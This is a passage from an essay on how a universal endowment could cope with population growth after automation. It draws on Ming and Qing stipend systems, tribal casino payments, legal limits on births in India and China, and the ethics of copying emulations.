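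However, if the public reliably supports children whose parents cannot, resources become a common pool again. Parents who know this have little reason to save for a bond, and those who care least about the rules can have the most children at other people's expense. Hardin made this complaint about the welfare state. A government that refuses to let children suffer must therefore either recover the cost from the parents or prevent the births.

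Recovering the cost from parents could work for most families. Suppose a child born without a bond receives $20,000 a year instead of a full portion, and the government deducts it from the parents' stipends. A couple whose stipends total $200,000 could support eight such children and keep $20,000 each. The children would be poorer than their classmates, which is an injustice to them, but they would not be destitute, and no other family would pay.

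The deductions end when the parents die, and the endowment then has to support their adult children. Paying each of them a fifth of a normal portion delays the dilution by only 2.3 doublings in their number, or 46 years if their number doubles every 20 years. Someone with a thousand children would owe $20 million a year from the start but receive a stipend of only $100,000. Unless that parent was rich enough to cover the rest, the government would have to prevent such births or make everyone else pay for the children.

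## Historical stipends paid to growing populations

Rulers and governments have sometimes promised an income to a group of people and their descendants, and then had to manage the payments as the group grew. Historians and economists have studied three such groups: the relatives of China's Ming emperors, the hereditary soldiers of the Qing dynasty, and Native American nations that share casino profits among their members. In each case, someone had to decide who counted as a member and who would get less when money ran short.

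### The Ming imperial clan

Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, wanted all his descendants to live well without working. Under the scale he set in 1395, a prince of the highest rank received 10,000 shi of grain a year. (A shi is about 100 litres, and an adult ate three or four a year.) The prince's eldest son inherited the title, while younger sons ranked lower and received less. But the eighth rank still paid 200 shi, enough to feed about fifty people, and male-line descendants never fell below it, however many of them there were. The law barred them from other occupations and from the examinations for government posts.

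Xu Guangqi, an official and scientist, collected these counts of the clan in the early 1600s:

| Date | Living members |
|---|---|
| Founder's reign (1368–98) | 58 |
| Yongle reign (1402–24) | 127 |
| Late 1560s | 28,000 |
| 1594 | 62,000 |
| 1604 | At least 80,000 |

Nearly two centuries before Malthus, Xu concluded that people double in number about every thirty years. His own figures imply that the clan doubled every 20 years on average, growing by about 3.5 percent a year, slightly faster than the Amish have grown recently. In 1492 the governor of Shanxi reported that one prince had 94 children. Estimates of the clan's size at the end of the dynasty in 1644 range from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand.

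In 1562 an official called Lin Run compared the grain the state owed the clan with the grain it had. The clan was due 8.53 million shi a year, more than twice the 4 million that the provinces sent to the capital. Shanxi kept 1.52 million shi for local use but owed its clansmen 3.12 million, and Henan kept 0.84 million but owed 1.92 million. Even if both provinces had given all the grain they kept to their clansmen and paid nothing to soldiers and officials, the clansmen would have received less than half of what the law promised.

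Lin's total averages roughly 300 shi per member. If the state had still owed that much per member in 1604, the bill would have been 24 million shi, almost as much as the entire land tax.

That tax had brought in about 29 million shi in 1393 and 27 million in 1578. Samurai Archives' *Ming Dynasty* explains that the state set tax quotas at the start of the dynasty and almost never reassessed them. Peng's *Military Pay during the Late Ming Period* says that state spending also stayed close to its original quotas. Hereditary soldiers in the late Ming still earned about what the founder had fixed, which was barely enough to live on. A better tax system would have helped the soldiers more than the clan. If revenue had grown by 1 percent a year from 1398 to 1604, it would have risen about eightfold, while the clan grew almost 1,400-fold.

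For a long time the court paid much less than the official stipends. *Poverty in the Imperial Clan* (Ha, 2026) examines 143 petitions for higher stipends made between 1411 and 1490. Most of the petitioners wanted rice, because the court had converted large parts of their income into worthless paper money. They also mentioned inflation, growing households and the cost of ceremonies. The court made temporary grants and paid some stipends in silver, then banned the petitions in 1490. Poverty spread among the lower ranks and contributed to crime, corruption and attempted rebellion.

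*The Clan Predicament and Northern Crisis of the Ming Dynasty* (Gu 2016) describes one such plot in Datong, on the northern frontier, where the state was failing to pay its troops and the emperor's relatives. Demoralized troops made the frontier more dangerous for the clansmen who lived there, and the clansmen's poverty made things worse for the troops. The founder had given his sons territories partly so that they would defend the dynasty, but a clansman called Zhu Chongzhuo planned a revolt, which failed only because of a mishap.

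Clansmen needed the court's permission to marry and to name their children. Officials often delayed it or wanted bribes, so some men were still unmarried in middle age. Later rules limited the number of concubines, and children from unapproved unions received a reduced stipend or none. A code of 1565 also cut stipends. These measures saved money partly by leaving people without legal families.

The court did not let clansmen take up other work or sit the examinations until near the end of the dynasty. Yang (2024), in *無罪而罰*, describes a clansman born in 1530 who hoped to become a great minister. The ban on examinations kept him out of government, so he turned to poetry and earned a good reputation for it. The court lifted the ban the year before he died, when he was old, bedridden and no longer interested.

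### The Qing banner households

The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty, had organized their followers into the Eight Banners, a hereditary army that included soldiers' families. According to *State-Sponsored Inequality*, the early followers and their descendants had the privilege of serving as soldiers and receiving stipends in perpetuity. But the Qing paid for a roughly fixed number of posts, so a new baby did not automatically raise spending. When a soldier retired or died, another man from his company took his post.

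The post of cavalry private paid 36 taels of silver and about 22 piculs of grain a year, at least twice what soldiers in the separate Han Chinese army earned, according to the historian Edward Rhoads in *Manchus and Han*. Men without a post had no stipend of their own. They could farm or hold government office, but the law barred them from trade and other occupations.

The number of men grew quickly at first. Moll-Murata (2016), in *Tributary Labour Relations in China During the Ming-Qing Transition*, cites estimates of 300,000 to 500,000 men in 1644 and 850,000 to 1.6 million in the early eighteenth century. Over 75 years, that is growth of between 0.7 and 2.2 percent a year. Estimates of how many men there were for each paid soldier differ even more. Those that Rhoads collects include the following:

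| Period or source | Men per paid soldier |
|---|---|
| Before 1644 | 3 |
| Mid-eighteenth century | 8 |
| Family and village records from Manchuria, to the early nineteenth century | About 10 |
| Late 1840s | 15 |
| Three Beijing companies, 1904 | About 2 |

Rhoads settles on ten males per soldier. He doubles this to include women and multiplies by 300,000 soldiers, which gives six million banner people in the late Qing. This is probably too high, because about half the soldiers were in Beijing, where posts were more plentiful. A 1908 census found only about 224,000 banner people in the part of the city where most of them lived. If there were about six banner people per soldier in Beijing and 20 per soldier elsewhere, the total would be nearer four million.

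Either way, each stipend had to support many more people than before. A private's silver came to 12 taels a year per man when there was one post for every three men, but only 3.6 when there was one for every ten. The novelist Lao She's father, a guard in Beijing, earned three taels a month. The family bought everything on credit, paid its debts when the money arrived, and then had to borrow again. Such poverty also had causes other than population growth. Prices rose while stipends stayed fixed, and many families had overspent or sold the land that the state had given them.

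The Qing tried many remedies. Early emperors cancelled debts, bought back mortgaged land and created extra posts for reservists. In the eighteenth century the Qianlong emperor removed many Han Chinese bannermen from the rolls, mostly in the provinces, and gave their places to Manchus and Mongols from Beijing. The removed bannermen's families had served for generations, but Han Chinese had the lowest standing of the three main ethnic groups in the banners. They made up about 35 percent of the men in the banners in 1644, but only about 20 percent of the soldiers by the late Qing.

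The state also tried to replace stipends with land. Over two decades in the early nineteenth century, it moved 698 banner households from Beijing to Shuangcheng in Manchuria. In the middle of the century, Beijing still had about 76,000 banner households, more than 100 times as many as the state had moved. Moll-Murata judges such resettlement campaigns "not greatly successful".

After the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–64, the government was short of money and cut stipends by 30 to 40 percent. It also turned its grants for weddings and funerals into loans. An edict of 1865 allowed bannermen to leave the banners and earn their own living, but Rhoads finds no evidence that many did. Those who left would have lost their right to lighter punishments, easier access to government jobs and the chance of a post.

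### Casino income in Native American nations

The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 gave Native American nations a legal framework for running casinos and, with federal approval, dividing some of the profits among their members. Their gaming revenue has reached $43.9 billion a year, according to High Country News' *How the gaming economy helps tribes navigate shifting policies*. Most nations don't pay their members a share. A 2003 government report found that only about 73 of the more than 200 nations with casinos had a plan for dividing the revenue. Payments range from a few hundred dollars a year to over a million.

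Each tribal nation sets its own membership rules, and since a 1978 Supreme Court decision, federal courts have largely stayed out of disputes about them. Some nations admit all descendants of people on a historical list. Others also require a minimum fraction of Native ancestry, known as *blood quantum*. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina requires one sixteenth. If someone with only Cherokee ancestors has children with a partner who has none, and each later generation does the same, the fraction halves every generation and falls below one sixteenth in the fifth generation of descendants. A blood-quantum rule can therefore stop the number of claimants from growing even if families are large.

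Payments can also prompt people who already qualify for membership to enroll. The Navajo Nation's rolls grew by about 30 percent, from about 306,000 people to nearly 400,000, in 2020 and 2021, when members could claim pandemic relief. Births could not have caused such a large increase so quickly.

As their membership grew, some nations have reduced payments and others have borrowed. At one point the Puyallup Tribe in Washington State was paying members $2,000 a month, which took $83.5 million of its casino's $126 million in net revenue. Critics within the tribe warned that rising membership would make this unaffordable. If revenue had stayed the same and membership had grown by 3 percent a year, the $2,000 payments would have taken all of it within 14 years.

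Payments can also end without population growth. The Mashantucket Pequot in Connecticut once paid adults around $100,000 a year from their Foxwoods casino. The payments stopped after gaming revenue fell and debts passed $2 billion.

The most bitter disputes are over disenrollment, the removal of people from the membership rolls, which was very rare before the casinos. *The Reluctant Watchdog* (2016), a law article that criticizes federal regulators for inaction, calls disenrollment linked to per-head payments "epidemic". It cites a federal appeals court that also attributed the spread of such disputes to casino money.

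The Pechanga Band in California illustrates the financial motive for removing members. Monthly payments to each member reportedly rose from $22,431 to $30,000 after the band disenrolled 250 people. Dividing an unchanged total among about 740 people instead of 990 would produce this increase, though the casino may also have earned more. The band says that it removes people who don't meet its membership requirements. One of those removed said that each of them had lost $1.6 million, along with the vote, health care and education benefits.

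Money doesn't explain every case. Some removals follow political feuds, and nations without large payments have disenrolled people too. Other nations have tried to prevent disenrollment, including the Federated Indians of Graton Rancheria, also in California, who amended their constitution to ban it.

California also has a fund that shares gaming money with tribal nations that have small casinos or none. It pays each eligible nation the same amount, up to $1.1 million a year. At the maximum, a nation of 50 people receives $22,000 per member and a nation of 1,000 receives $1,100. The payment per member falls as a nation grows, as it would under a world endowment with fixed national shares.

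The payments have mostly been good for families. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) reports that they may have raised average living standards on reservations. The best evidence comes from the Eastern Cherokee, because researchers were already following local children when the casino payments began. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* reports that every tribal member received a percentage of the profits, regardless of age or work status, and that the benefits for children lasted to at least age 21. Randall Akee and colleagues found in 2010 that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households about one more year of schooling.

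The payments also had drawbacks. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* (Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier findings of more accidental deaths in months with large payments. Most people interviewed in California for *Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health* welcomed the casino money, but some complained strongly about dividing it per head.

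### Whether the payments caused the growth

The Ming rule rewarded large families, since each additional son brought another stipend. The stipends also let clansmen marry, support concubines and feed their children in bad years. China's population as a whole grew by well under 1 percent a year, so something about the clan's position must have made its population grow much faster.

Wealth alone could explain much of this growth. Stevan Harrell and Ted Telford found in Chinese genealogies that rich branches of a family grew much faster than poor ones, although nobody paid the rich branches for each child. We can't separate the effect of being rich from the effect of earning more with every birth using the Ming records. But the records show that a privileged group could keep growing quickly for two centuries in a society without modern contraception.

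The banners are better evidence that a population can outgrow its stipends even when the stipends do little to cause the growth. In one family in Manchuria, the generation living in the early nineteenth century had 87 males, but only three of them were soldiers. The family kept growing even though few of its members ever held paid posts, probably because families there could farm.

Growth also seems to have slowed once posts became scarce. Estimates of the whole banner population, including women, children and servants, run from 2.6 to 4.9 million for the early eighteenth century. If the late Qing total was four to six million, the annual change was between a slight fall and a 0.5 percent rise. Poverty may have held births down, but the figures are rough, and massacres during the Taiping Rebellion and the removal of Han Chinese bannermen also reduced the total. Wang Feng, James Lee and Cameron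 Campbell concluded in 1995 that married couples in the Qing imperial lineage deliberately limited births long before China's modern fall in fertility.

Of the three cases, only the casino payments went to a population with modern birth control. *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians* (Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner, 2023) compares conceptions in the months after payments with those in other months, using births to local white women as a control. It attributes about 70 additional births to the payments up to 2006, roughly 6 percent of births to women aged 20 and over in that decade. The increase was mainly in first births, and there was none among teenagers.

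As with Alaska's dividend, some of these births may have come earlier than they otherwise would have. Bruckner and colleagues found a sign of the opposite effect. Women whose families had received the money during the women's childhood stayed in education longer and had children later. Nothing in these studies suggests growth like the Ming clan's.

### How an automated economy would differ

Ming princes could have dozens of children because they could support many women. Most countries now ban polygamy, and few women would agree to it if they had their own incomes. But artificial wombs and robot carers would let people have children without partners, so a government that wanted to limit family size would have to regulate the machines or the number of births.

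Bans on work made poverty much worse in both Chinese cases. Bannermen in the countryside, who could farm or fish, were better off than those in the cities, who depended entirely on stipends. Full automation would put nearly everyone in the position of the city bannermen, even with no law against working, because few people could earn a living. The Ming and Qing eventually tried letting people support themselves, but that reform would be of little use after full automation.

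The biggest difference in the other direction is the tax base. An economy run by machines could grow by much more than 3.5 percent a year for a long time, and a fixed share of its output could then keep up even with a population growing as fast as the Ming clan did. Linking the stipend to total output would also avoid the problem the bannermen had, whose pay was fixed while prices rose. Both advantages would last only as long as output kept growing.

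The Chinese groups were also small minorities living on other people's taxes. At most about 2 percent of the population belonged to the banners, and the Ming clan was far smaller. Their incomes depended on an emperor they could petition but not vote out. If an endowment supported everyone, its claimants would be the voters, and they would probably defend it better than Ming clansmen could defend their rice stipends.

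Voters can also increase their own shares by excluding others, as the disenrollment disputes show. Emulations, copies and heavily enhanced people would be easier to exclude than relatives whose families had belonged for generations. Removal from a universal endowment would also do more harm, because the people removed might have no other way to get an income, whereas those disenrolled by a Native nation are still American citizens who can look for jobs.

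The Ming case also gives reason to doubt that governments will make good use of a long warning. The court was receiving complaints about stipends by 1411, when the clan had little more than a hundred members and changing the rules would have hurt few people, but it did not open the examinations to clansmen until 1606. Throughout that time, paying the next generation a little less was easier than changing a rule the founder had made for his own family.

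## Reproductive freedom and legal limits on births

Ming officials could keep a clansman from marrying by withholding permission. A government that limited births today would restrict the right to decide how many children to have, which nearly every country has endorsed. But the legal texts protect less than that description suggests, and courts have let governments penalize large families in several ways.

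### What the treaties protect

Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives adults the right "to marry and to found a family" (reprinted in Brueggemann and Newman 1998, *For Better, for Worse*). It doesn't mention the number of children, and one is enough to found a family. The Declaration isn't a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 is binding on the states that have joined it. Article 23 of the Covenant, quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to marry and found a family*, requires them to recognize the same right and doesn't mention a number of children either.

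The right to choose how many children to have first appeared at a UN conference in Tehran. According to the United Nations' *Proclamation of Teheran* (1968), parents have a basic right "to determine freely and responsibly the number and the spacing of their children". The delegates were partly trying to slow population growth. A resolution in the United Nations' *Final Act of the International Conference on Human Rights* (1968) warns that rapid growth in some regions was hindering the fight against hunger and poverty and so impairing human rights. It also recalls that nations are sovereign over their population policies, with due regard to each family's freedom to choose its size. Neither document is legally binding.

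The 1979 convention on discrimination against women binds the states that have ratified it, which include India and China but not the United States. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes it as the only human rights treaty to mention family planning. Article 16(1)(e) gives women and men "the same rights" to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. Read literally, this forbids a husband from deciding for his wife but does not rule out a legal limit that applies equally to both. In 1994, the committee that monitors the convention rejected this narrow reading, writing that governments must not limit the decision either. States have to take the committee's views seriously, but those views are not part of the treaty.

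The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo stated the right most broadly. Its Programme of Action, quoted by the Center for Reproductive Rights (2020), gives the right to "all couples and individuals", which includes single people. The programme also encourages governments to rely on education and voluntary measures rather than incentives and disincentives. It is not binding, and under its principles, carrying it out is the sovereign right of each country.

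None of the treaties defines "responsibly". The Cairo programme repeats an explanation from an earlier conference in Bucharest, that people should consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities to the community. This is guidance for people making the decision and doesn't authorize anyone to overrule them, though a government could argue that someone who has ten children at the expense of a shared endowment has ignored the community. The committee that monitors the Covenant supports the first reading, having written in 1990 that family planning policies should not be compulsory or discriminatory.

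### Force, penalties, lost benefits and missing subsidies

Whether a limit on births is legal depends largely on what happens to people who exceed it.

| Government action | Example | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Sterilization or abortion without consent | Prohibited, and sometimes an international crime |
| Penalty | A fine, or the loss of a job or elected office | UN committees object, but some national courts have allowed it |
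| Loss of a benefit | No welfare payments for a third child | Often lawful if it doesn't discriminate |
| No subsidy | The state doesn't pay for fertility treatment | Generally lawful |

From 2017, Britain gave low-income families no extra support for a third or later child, which cost them about £3,500 a year per child by the mid-2020s. The UK Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2021. Mary Reader, Jonathan Portes and Ruth Patrick found that it reduced births only slightly, so its main effect was to make large families poorer. The government ended the rule in April 2026 to reduce child poverty.

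After full automation, the legal distinction between withholding a benefit and imposing a penalty would be much harder to defend. A British parent who lost the payment could still look for work. If the endowment were almost everyone's only income, denying a third child a share would leave that child with nothing. The Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to help parents provide an adequate standard of living and to protect children from punishment for what their parents do. A government could therefore make parents post a bond or charge them for an extra child, but it could not easily cut the child's own stipend.

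### India's two-child rule

A 1994 law in the Indian state of Haryana barred anyone with more than two living children from serving on village and district councils. It allowed a one-year grace period so that people would not lose their seats over pregnancies that had already begun. Council members who had a third child after the grace period had to leave office. Some went to court, arguing that the rule was arbitrary, had nothing to do with their ability to serve, and violated their personal liberty and freedom of religion.

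In *Javed & Ors. vs. State of Haryana & Ors* (2003), the Supreme Court of India rejected every argument against a rule barring people with more than two living children from holding office in local councils. The judges held that standing for election is not a fundamental right, so a legislature can attach conditions to it, and they considered the rule a reasonable disincentive in line with national population policy. On personal liberty, they reasoned that social and economic justice would be impossible without population control because "our materialistic resources are limited and the claimants are many". This is very close to the argument for limiting births to protect an endowment. But the ruling doesn't support every kind of limit. The judges noted that India, as a democracy, had kept to minimal disincentives and had not made it an offence to have too many children, which they believed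 China had done.

The women's organization AIDWA (2003), in *On SC Verdict on Two-Child Norm*, objected that the *Javed* ruling contradicted the Cairo programme and created an underclass excluded from elected office. In 2024 the Supreme Court of India relied on *Javed* to uphold a similar rule for recruits to a state job in Rajasthan. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Demography, Democracy and Population Policies* describes a bill in Uttar Pradesh that would have tied government jobs, local office and welfare to having no more than two children, and notes that some of the rhetoric around the bill was directed at religious communities.

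The rules seem to have changed behaviour, partly in harmful ways. The economists S Anukriti and Abhishek Chakravarti compared states with and without the rules and found that the rules reduced third births but also made the ratio of boys to girls more uneven among upper-caste families. The researcher Nirmala Buch interviewed people in five states and found men who had deserted pregnant wives, couples who had given children away, and women who had aborted girls, all to keep or win a council seat. The penalty was only the loss of a village office, so a rule that threatened someone's whole income could cause more harm.

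On 4 November 2026, two Supreme Court judges concluded that such laws were no longer relevant. According to Yadav's *Laws penalising having more than 2 children have become irrelevant*, they pointed to the fall in India's fertility rate from 3 to 1.9 since *Javed*. They also objected that the laws forced people to choose between having children and taking part in democracy. Hindustan Times' *Policies need to be in tune with reality* (2026) reports that they warned women could suffer most. The judges halted proceedings against a village head in Maharashtra who had lost her post over a third child. They asked a larger bench to decide whether such laws are valid, so *Javed* remains the law for now.

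Seven states had already repealed the rule and fifteen had no such policy, according to a survey of state laws that was submitted to the court in August and described by LiveLaw. States that still had the rule included Assam, Goa, Gujarat, Maharashtra, Odisha and Uttarakhand. Haryana dropped its rule in 2006, three years after winning the case. Andhra Pradesh repealed its version in 2024, while its chief minister was talking about reserving local office for people with more than two children.

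The judges of 2003 and 2026 disagreed partly about rights, but the birth rate had also changed between those years. If a right to choose family size weakens whenever a court believes resources are running out, it protects people least when a government is most likely to want limits.

### China's one-child policy

China introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and 1980, but most provinces soon let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and most ethnic minorities could have two or more. Gu Baochang and colleagues calculated in 2007 that only about 35 percent of the population lived under a strict one-child rule, and that women would have had an average of 1.47 children if everyone had followed the rules that applied to them.

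Parents who broke the rules had to pay a "social maintenance fee", which could be several times their yearly income, and state employees could lose their jobs. The film director Zhang Yimou paid 7.5 million yuan, over a million dollars, for having three children. The very rich could in effect buy the right to have more children. The fees also gave officials a source of revenue, and 24 provinces together collected about 20 billion yuan in 2012. Officials' careers also depended on meeting birth targets, because under the "one-vote veto" missing the target could cancel out everything else an official had achieved that year.

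The pressure on officials helps explain why they so often used force to carry out a policy of fees and permits. In 1983 alone, doctors performed about 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many of them under compulsion. As late as 2012, officials in Shaanxi forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion in her seventh month after her family failed to pay 40,000 yuan. The 2010 census counted about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the plan, who had trouble going to school, seeing a doctor or travelling. Many parents who wanted a son aborted girls, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

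Demographers disagree about how many births China's limits prevented. The government's figure is 400 million. Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang think this is far too high, since fertility had already fallen from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979 and would probably have kept falling as China grew richer. The economist Amartya Sen compared China with the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman between 1979 and 1991 through education and voluntary family planning. China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 over the same period. In 2017, Daniel Goodkind defended a figure close to the official one. He compared China with other countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and estimated that its population in 2015 was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would have been without the limits.

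Part of this dispute is about which policies to count. Goodkind includes the 1970s campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, which also put heavy pressure on couples. His critics mostly ask what the one-child rule added after 1980. Sen's comparison of China with Kerala suggests that the rule added little, although Kerala is much smaller and had unusually good schools.

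Even the official figure of 400 million is small next to a large reserve. With that many more people, China would now have about 1.8 billion instead of 1.4 billion, a difference of about a third of a doubling. A ten-thousandfold reserve allows 13.3 doublings, so a comparable policy would make no sense early on, when the reserve had barely been touched.

Births hardly recovered when the limit ended. In 2013 China allowed a second child if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples qualified, but only about 1.5 million had applied by mid-2015. From 2016 every couple could have two children. Births rose from 16.6 million to 17.9 million that year, then fell almost every year, and reached 7.9 million in 2025 even though China had raised the limit to three. A generation of only children may have come to see one child as normal, but the policy can't be the main explanation, because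 South Korea and Taiwan have even lower fertility and never had a one-child rule.

### Whether people would accept a limit

Few surveys have asked people about legal limits on births. The clearest result comes from China, where 76 percent of respondents told the Pew Research Center in 2008 that they approved of the one-child policy. Some may have hesitated to criticize the government to an interviewer, but the result is still believable, because officials had said for decades that the policy was making the country richer, and many people did not want a large family anyway.

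During India's Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties, officials had sterilization quotas. They withheld pay, ration cards and licences from people who refused, and the police sometimes rounded men up. Doctors sterilized about eight million people in a year. Gandhi's party lost the next election heavily, especially in the northern states where the campaign had been harshest. Voters had other complaints about the Emergency, but Indian politicians avoided compulsory family planning for many years afterwards.

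People also accept a limit more easily if they don't expect to reach it. A two-child limit would conflict with the ideal of the 45 percent of Americans who chose three or more children in the Gallup survey of ideal family size, but hardly anyone would object on their own behalf to a limit of ten. Opposition to any limit would come mostly from groups such as the Amish and Haredim, who consider a large family a religious duty. A government would therefore find a limit easiest to pass long before it was needed, while these groups were still small. If they kept growing, they would eventually have the votes to repeal it, so the limit would be hardest to keep when it was needed.

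### Whether anyone has a right to more than one child

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends legal limits on births in *One Child* (2016). She argues that a right has to protect something people need for a decent life. In her view, having a family might qualify, but one child is enough for that, so wanting a second doesn't give people a right to one. She also argues that even real rights don't allow people to seriously harm others, and that extra children contribute to such harm in an overpopulated world. No single birth makes a noticeable difference, but she thinks the same is true of polluting cars, which governments regulate. Conly would start with education and free contraception, then use tax incentives, and finally fines. She rejects forced abortion and sterilization.

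Many parents would dispute the first step. Someone who wants a brother or sister for their child, or whose religion tells them to welcome every pregnancy, may not regard a second child as optional. The step about harm is stronger but depends on circumstances. If women have 1.6 children on average, or if a ten-thousandfold reserve is nearly untouched, another birth takes almost nothing from anyone. Once the reserve began to run short, Conly's reasoning would support a limit of about two children per woman, since that would stop growth without halving each generation, as a limit of one would.

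Many of Conly's critics appeal to bodily autonomy. The philosopher Christine Overall agrees that people should have few children and suggests a moral limit of one per adult, but she opposes making it law because the state would have to enforce it on women's bodies. Conly can answer that a fine doesn't interfere with anyone's body. China shows how weak that answer can be in practice. A woman who is already pregnant and can't pay must either end the pregnancy or break the law, and officials with a target to meet will press her to end it.

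One objection to limits on births is that they burden some people more than others. Betsy Hartmann argued in *Reproductive Rights and Wrongs* (1987) that population programmes have mostly targeted poor women while ignoring the consumption of the rich. Flat fines stop only people who can't afford them. Fines in proportion to wealth would be fairer, but any limit would still restrict a family whose religion encourages many children far more than a couple who wanted one child.

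Governments may also abuse the power to limit births. To enforce a limit, officials need to know who is pregnant and how many children each person has, and they can use the same information to force people to have more. In 1966 Romania banned abortion for most women who had fewer than four children and restricted contraception. The fertility rate almost doubled in a year, many women died after illegal abortions, and the state later made women take pregnancy tests at work. Conly's proposal is far milder, but a later government could use the records kept under it for a different purpose.

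### When nobody is pregnant

Artificial wombs would remove most of the bodily autonomy objection to legal limits on births, because the government could license the machines and refuse to let someone start a new pregnancy without touching anyone's body. It would have to act before gestation began. Switching off a womb that held a developing fetus would raise the moral questions about abortion, but the usual argument that a woman may decide what happens inside her own body would not apply.

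Courts already limit reproduction more readily when it takes place outside the body. In *Evans v. United Kingdom* (2007), a woman whose ovaries had been removed wanted to use frozen embryos, her last chance of having a genetically related child, after her former partner withdrew his consent. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the decision to become a parent is part of private life, but let Britain require the former partner's consent. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor with at least 550 children to stop donating and set a penalty of €100,000 for each violation. It put the interests of the children, who had hundreds of half-siblings, above his wish to have more.

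Even after these cases, the right to found a family could include assisted reproduction. An infertile woman, or a man without a partner, might have no other way to have a child, and it would be unfair to protect other people's first two children but not theirs. The women's rights convention also includes access to the "means" of exercising the right. Its drafters were mainly thinking of contraception, but the word could cover an artificial womb.

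The right to have children is much harder to extend to a thousandth child. People value parenthood largely because they get to raise and know their children, and nobody can raise and know a thousand. A generous limit would prevent such extreme cases while placing almost no burden on ordinary families. In the earlier example of a country with a million adults, one in a thousand has a thousand children, and the next generation is 80 percent larger. If the law let each adult have at most ten, those thousand people would have 10,000 children instead of a million, and the next generation would be 19 percent smaller. The limit would not affect communities in which everyone has six children, but it would prevent the fastest growth that artificial wombs make possible.

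The equality objection still partly applies. Licensing artificial wombs would no longer burden women more than men, but it could still discriminate between religions or between rich and poor. Women who carried their own children might escape the limit. To close that gap, the government would have to regulate pregnancy again. The danger of abuse could increase if most people depended on artificial wombs, because whoever controlled the licences could then decide which groups had children.

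### Whether the right covers copying

A second running copy of an emulation isn't a child in the usual sense, because it is an adult with the original's memories and nobody has to raise it. The treaties protect decisions about "children". The closest biological comparison is human reproductive cloning, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits, and this counts against a right to copy. The comparison is imperfect because a clone begins as a baby and shares only the original's genes. A person might still have a strong claim to keep a backup, but that claim comes from their interest in staying alive, which one running copy satisfies.

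Bostrom and Shulman list reproduction with speech and thought as freedoms that would "require adaptation" for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this with campaign finance laws, which may restrict how billionaires and corporations use their freedom of speech. Such laws let everyone keep the freedom but stop a few from using it on a scale that overwhelms everyone else. However, in 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations as a violation of free speech. Limits on copying are easier to justify, because every new claimant on a fixed endowment reduces the others' shares, whereas one person's speech doesn't automatically take anything from another.

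Emulations are much easier to copy than other people, so different rules for copying them needn't imply that they matter less. Under the test Shulman and Bostrom apply to limits on digital minds, a limit on copying is fair if biological people would also face it once they could duplicate themselves. A rule that stopped an emulation from having even one child (a new person who starts life without anyone's memories) would probably fail this test if everyone else could have two.

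Bodily autonomy is the weakest of the objections to Conly when applied to copying, because copying doesn't require pregnancy. But limits on copying could intrude on the mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a powerful AI could create other conscious beings inside its own mind and mistreat them, so they think regulation may have to extend to private thought. They also think governments would need to monitor any privately owned computer able to run a mind, which for an emulation would be like having the police search its mind.

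They suggest making such searches less intrusive by using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. This would protect people's secrets from a curious official, but not from a government that had made the wrong things illegal. Such a government could use an inspector that finds every unlicensed copy to find every dissident too, and emulations could not avoid the search because they can exist only on the hardware being searched.

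Copies made in violation of the law would still be people. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit these copies' political power so that nobody gains by making them illegally. That is easier to justify than cutting off their income, because a copy can live without a full vote but needs income to pay for the electricity it runs on. Limiting their political power would still punish copies for how they came to exist, as China punished children born in violation of its birth rules by refusing to register them.
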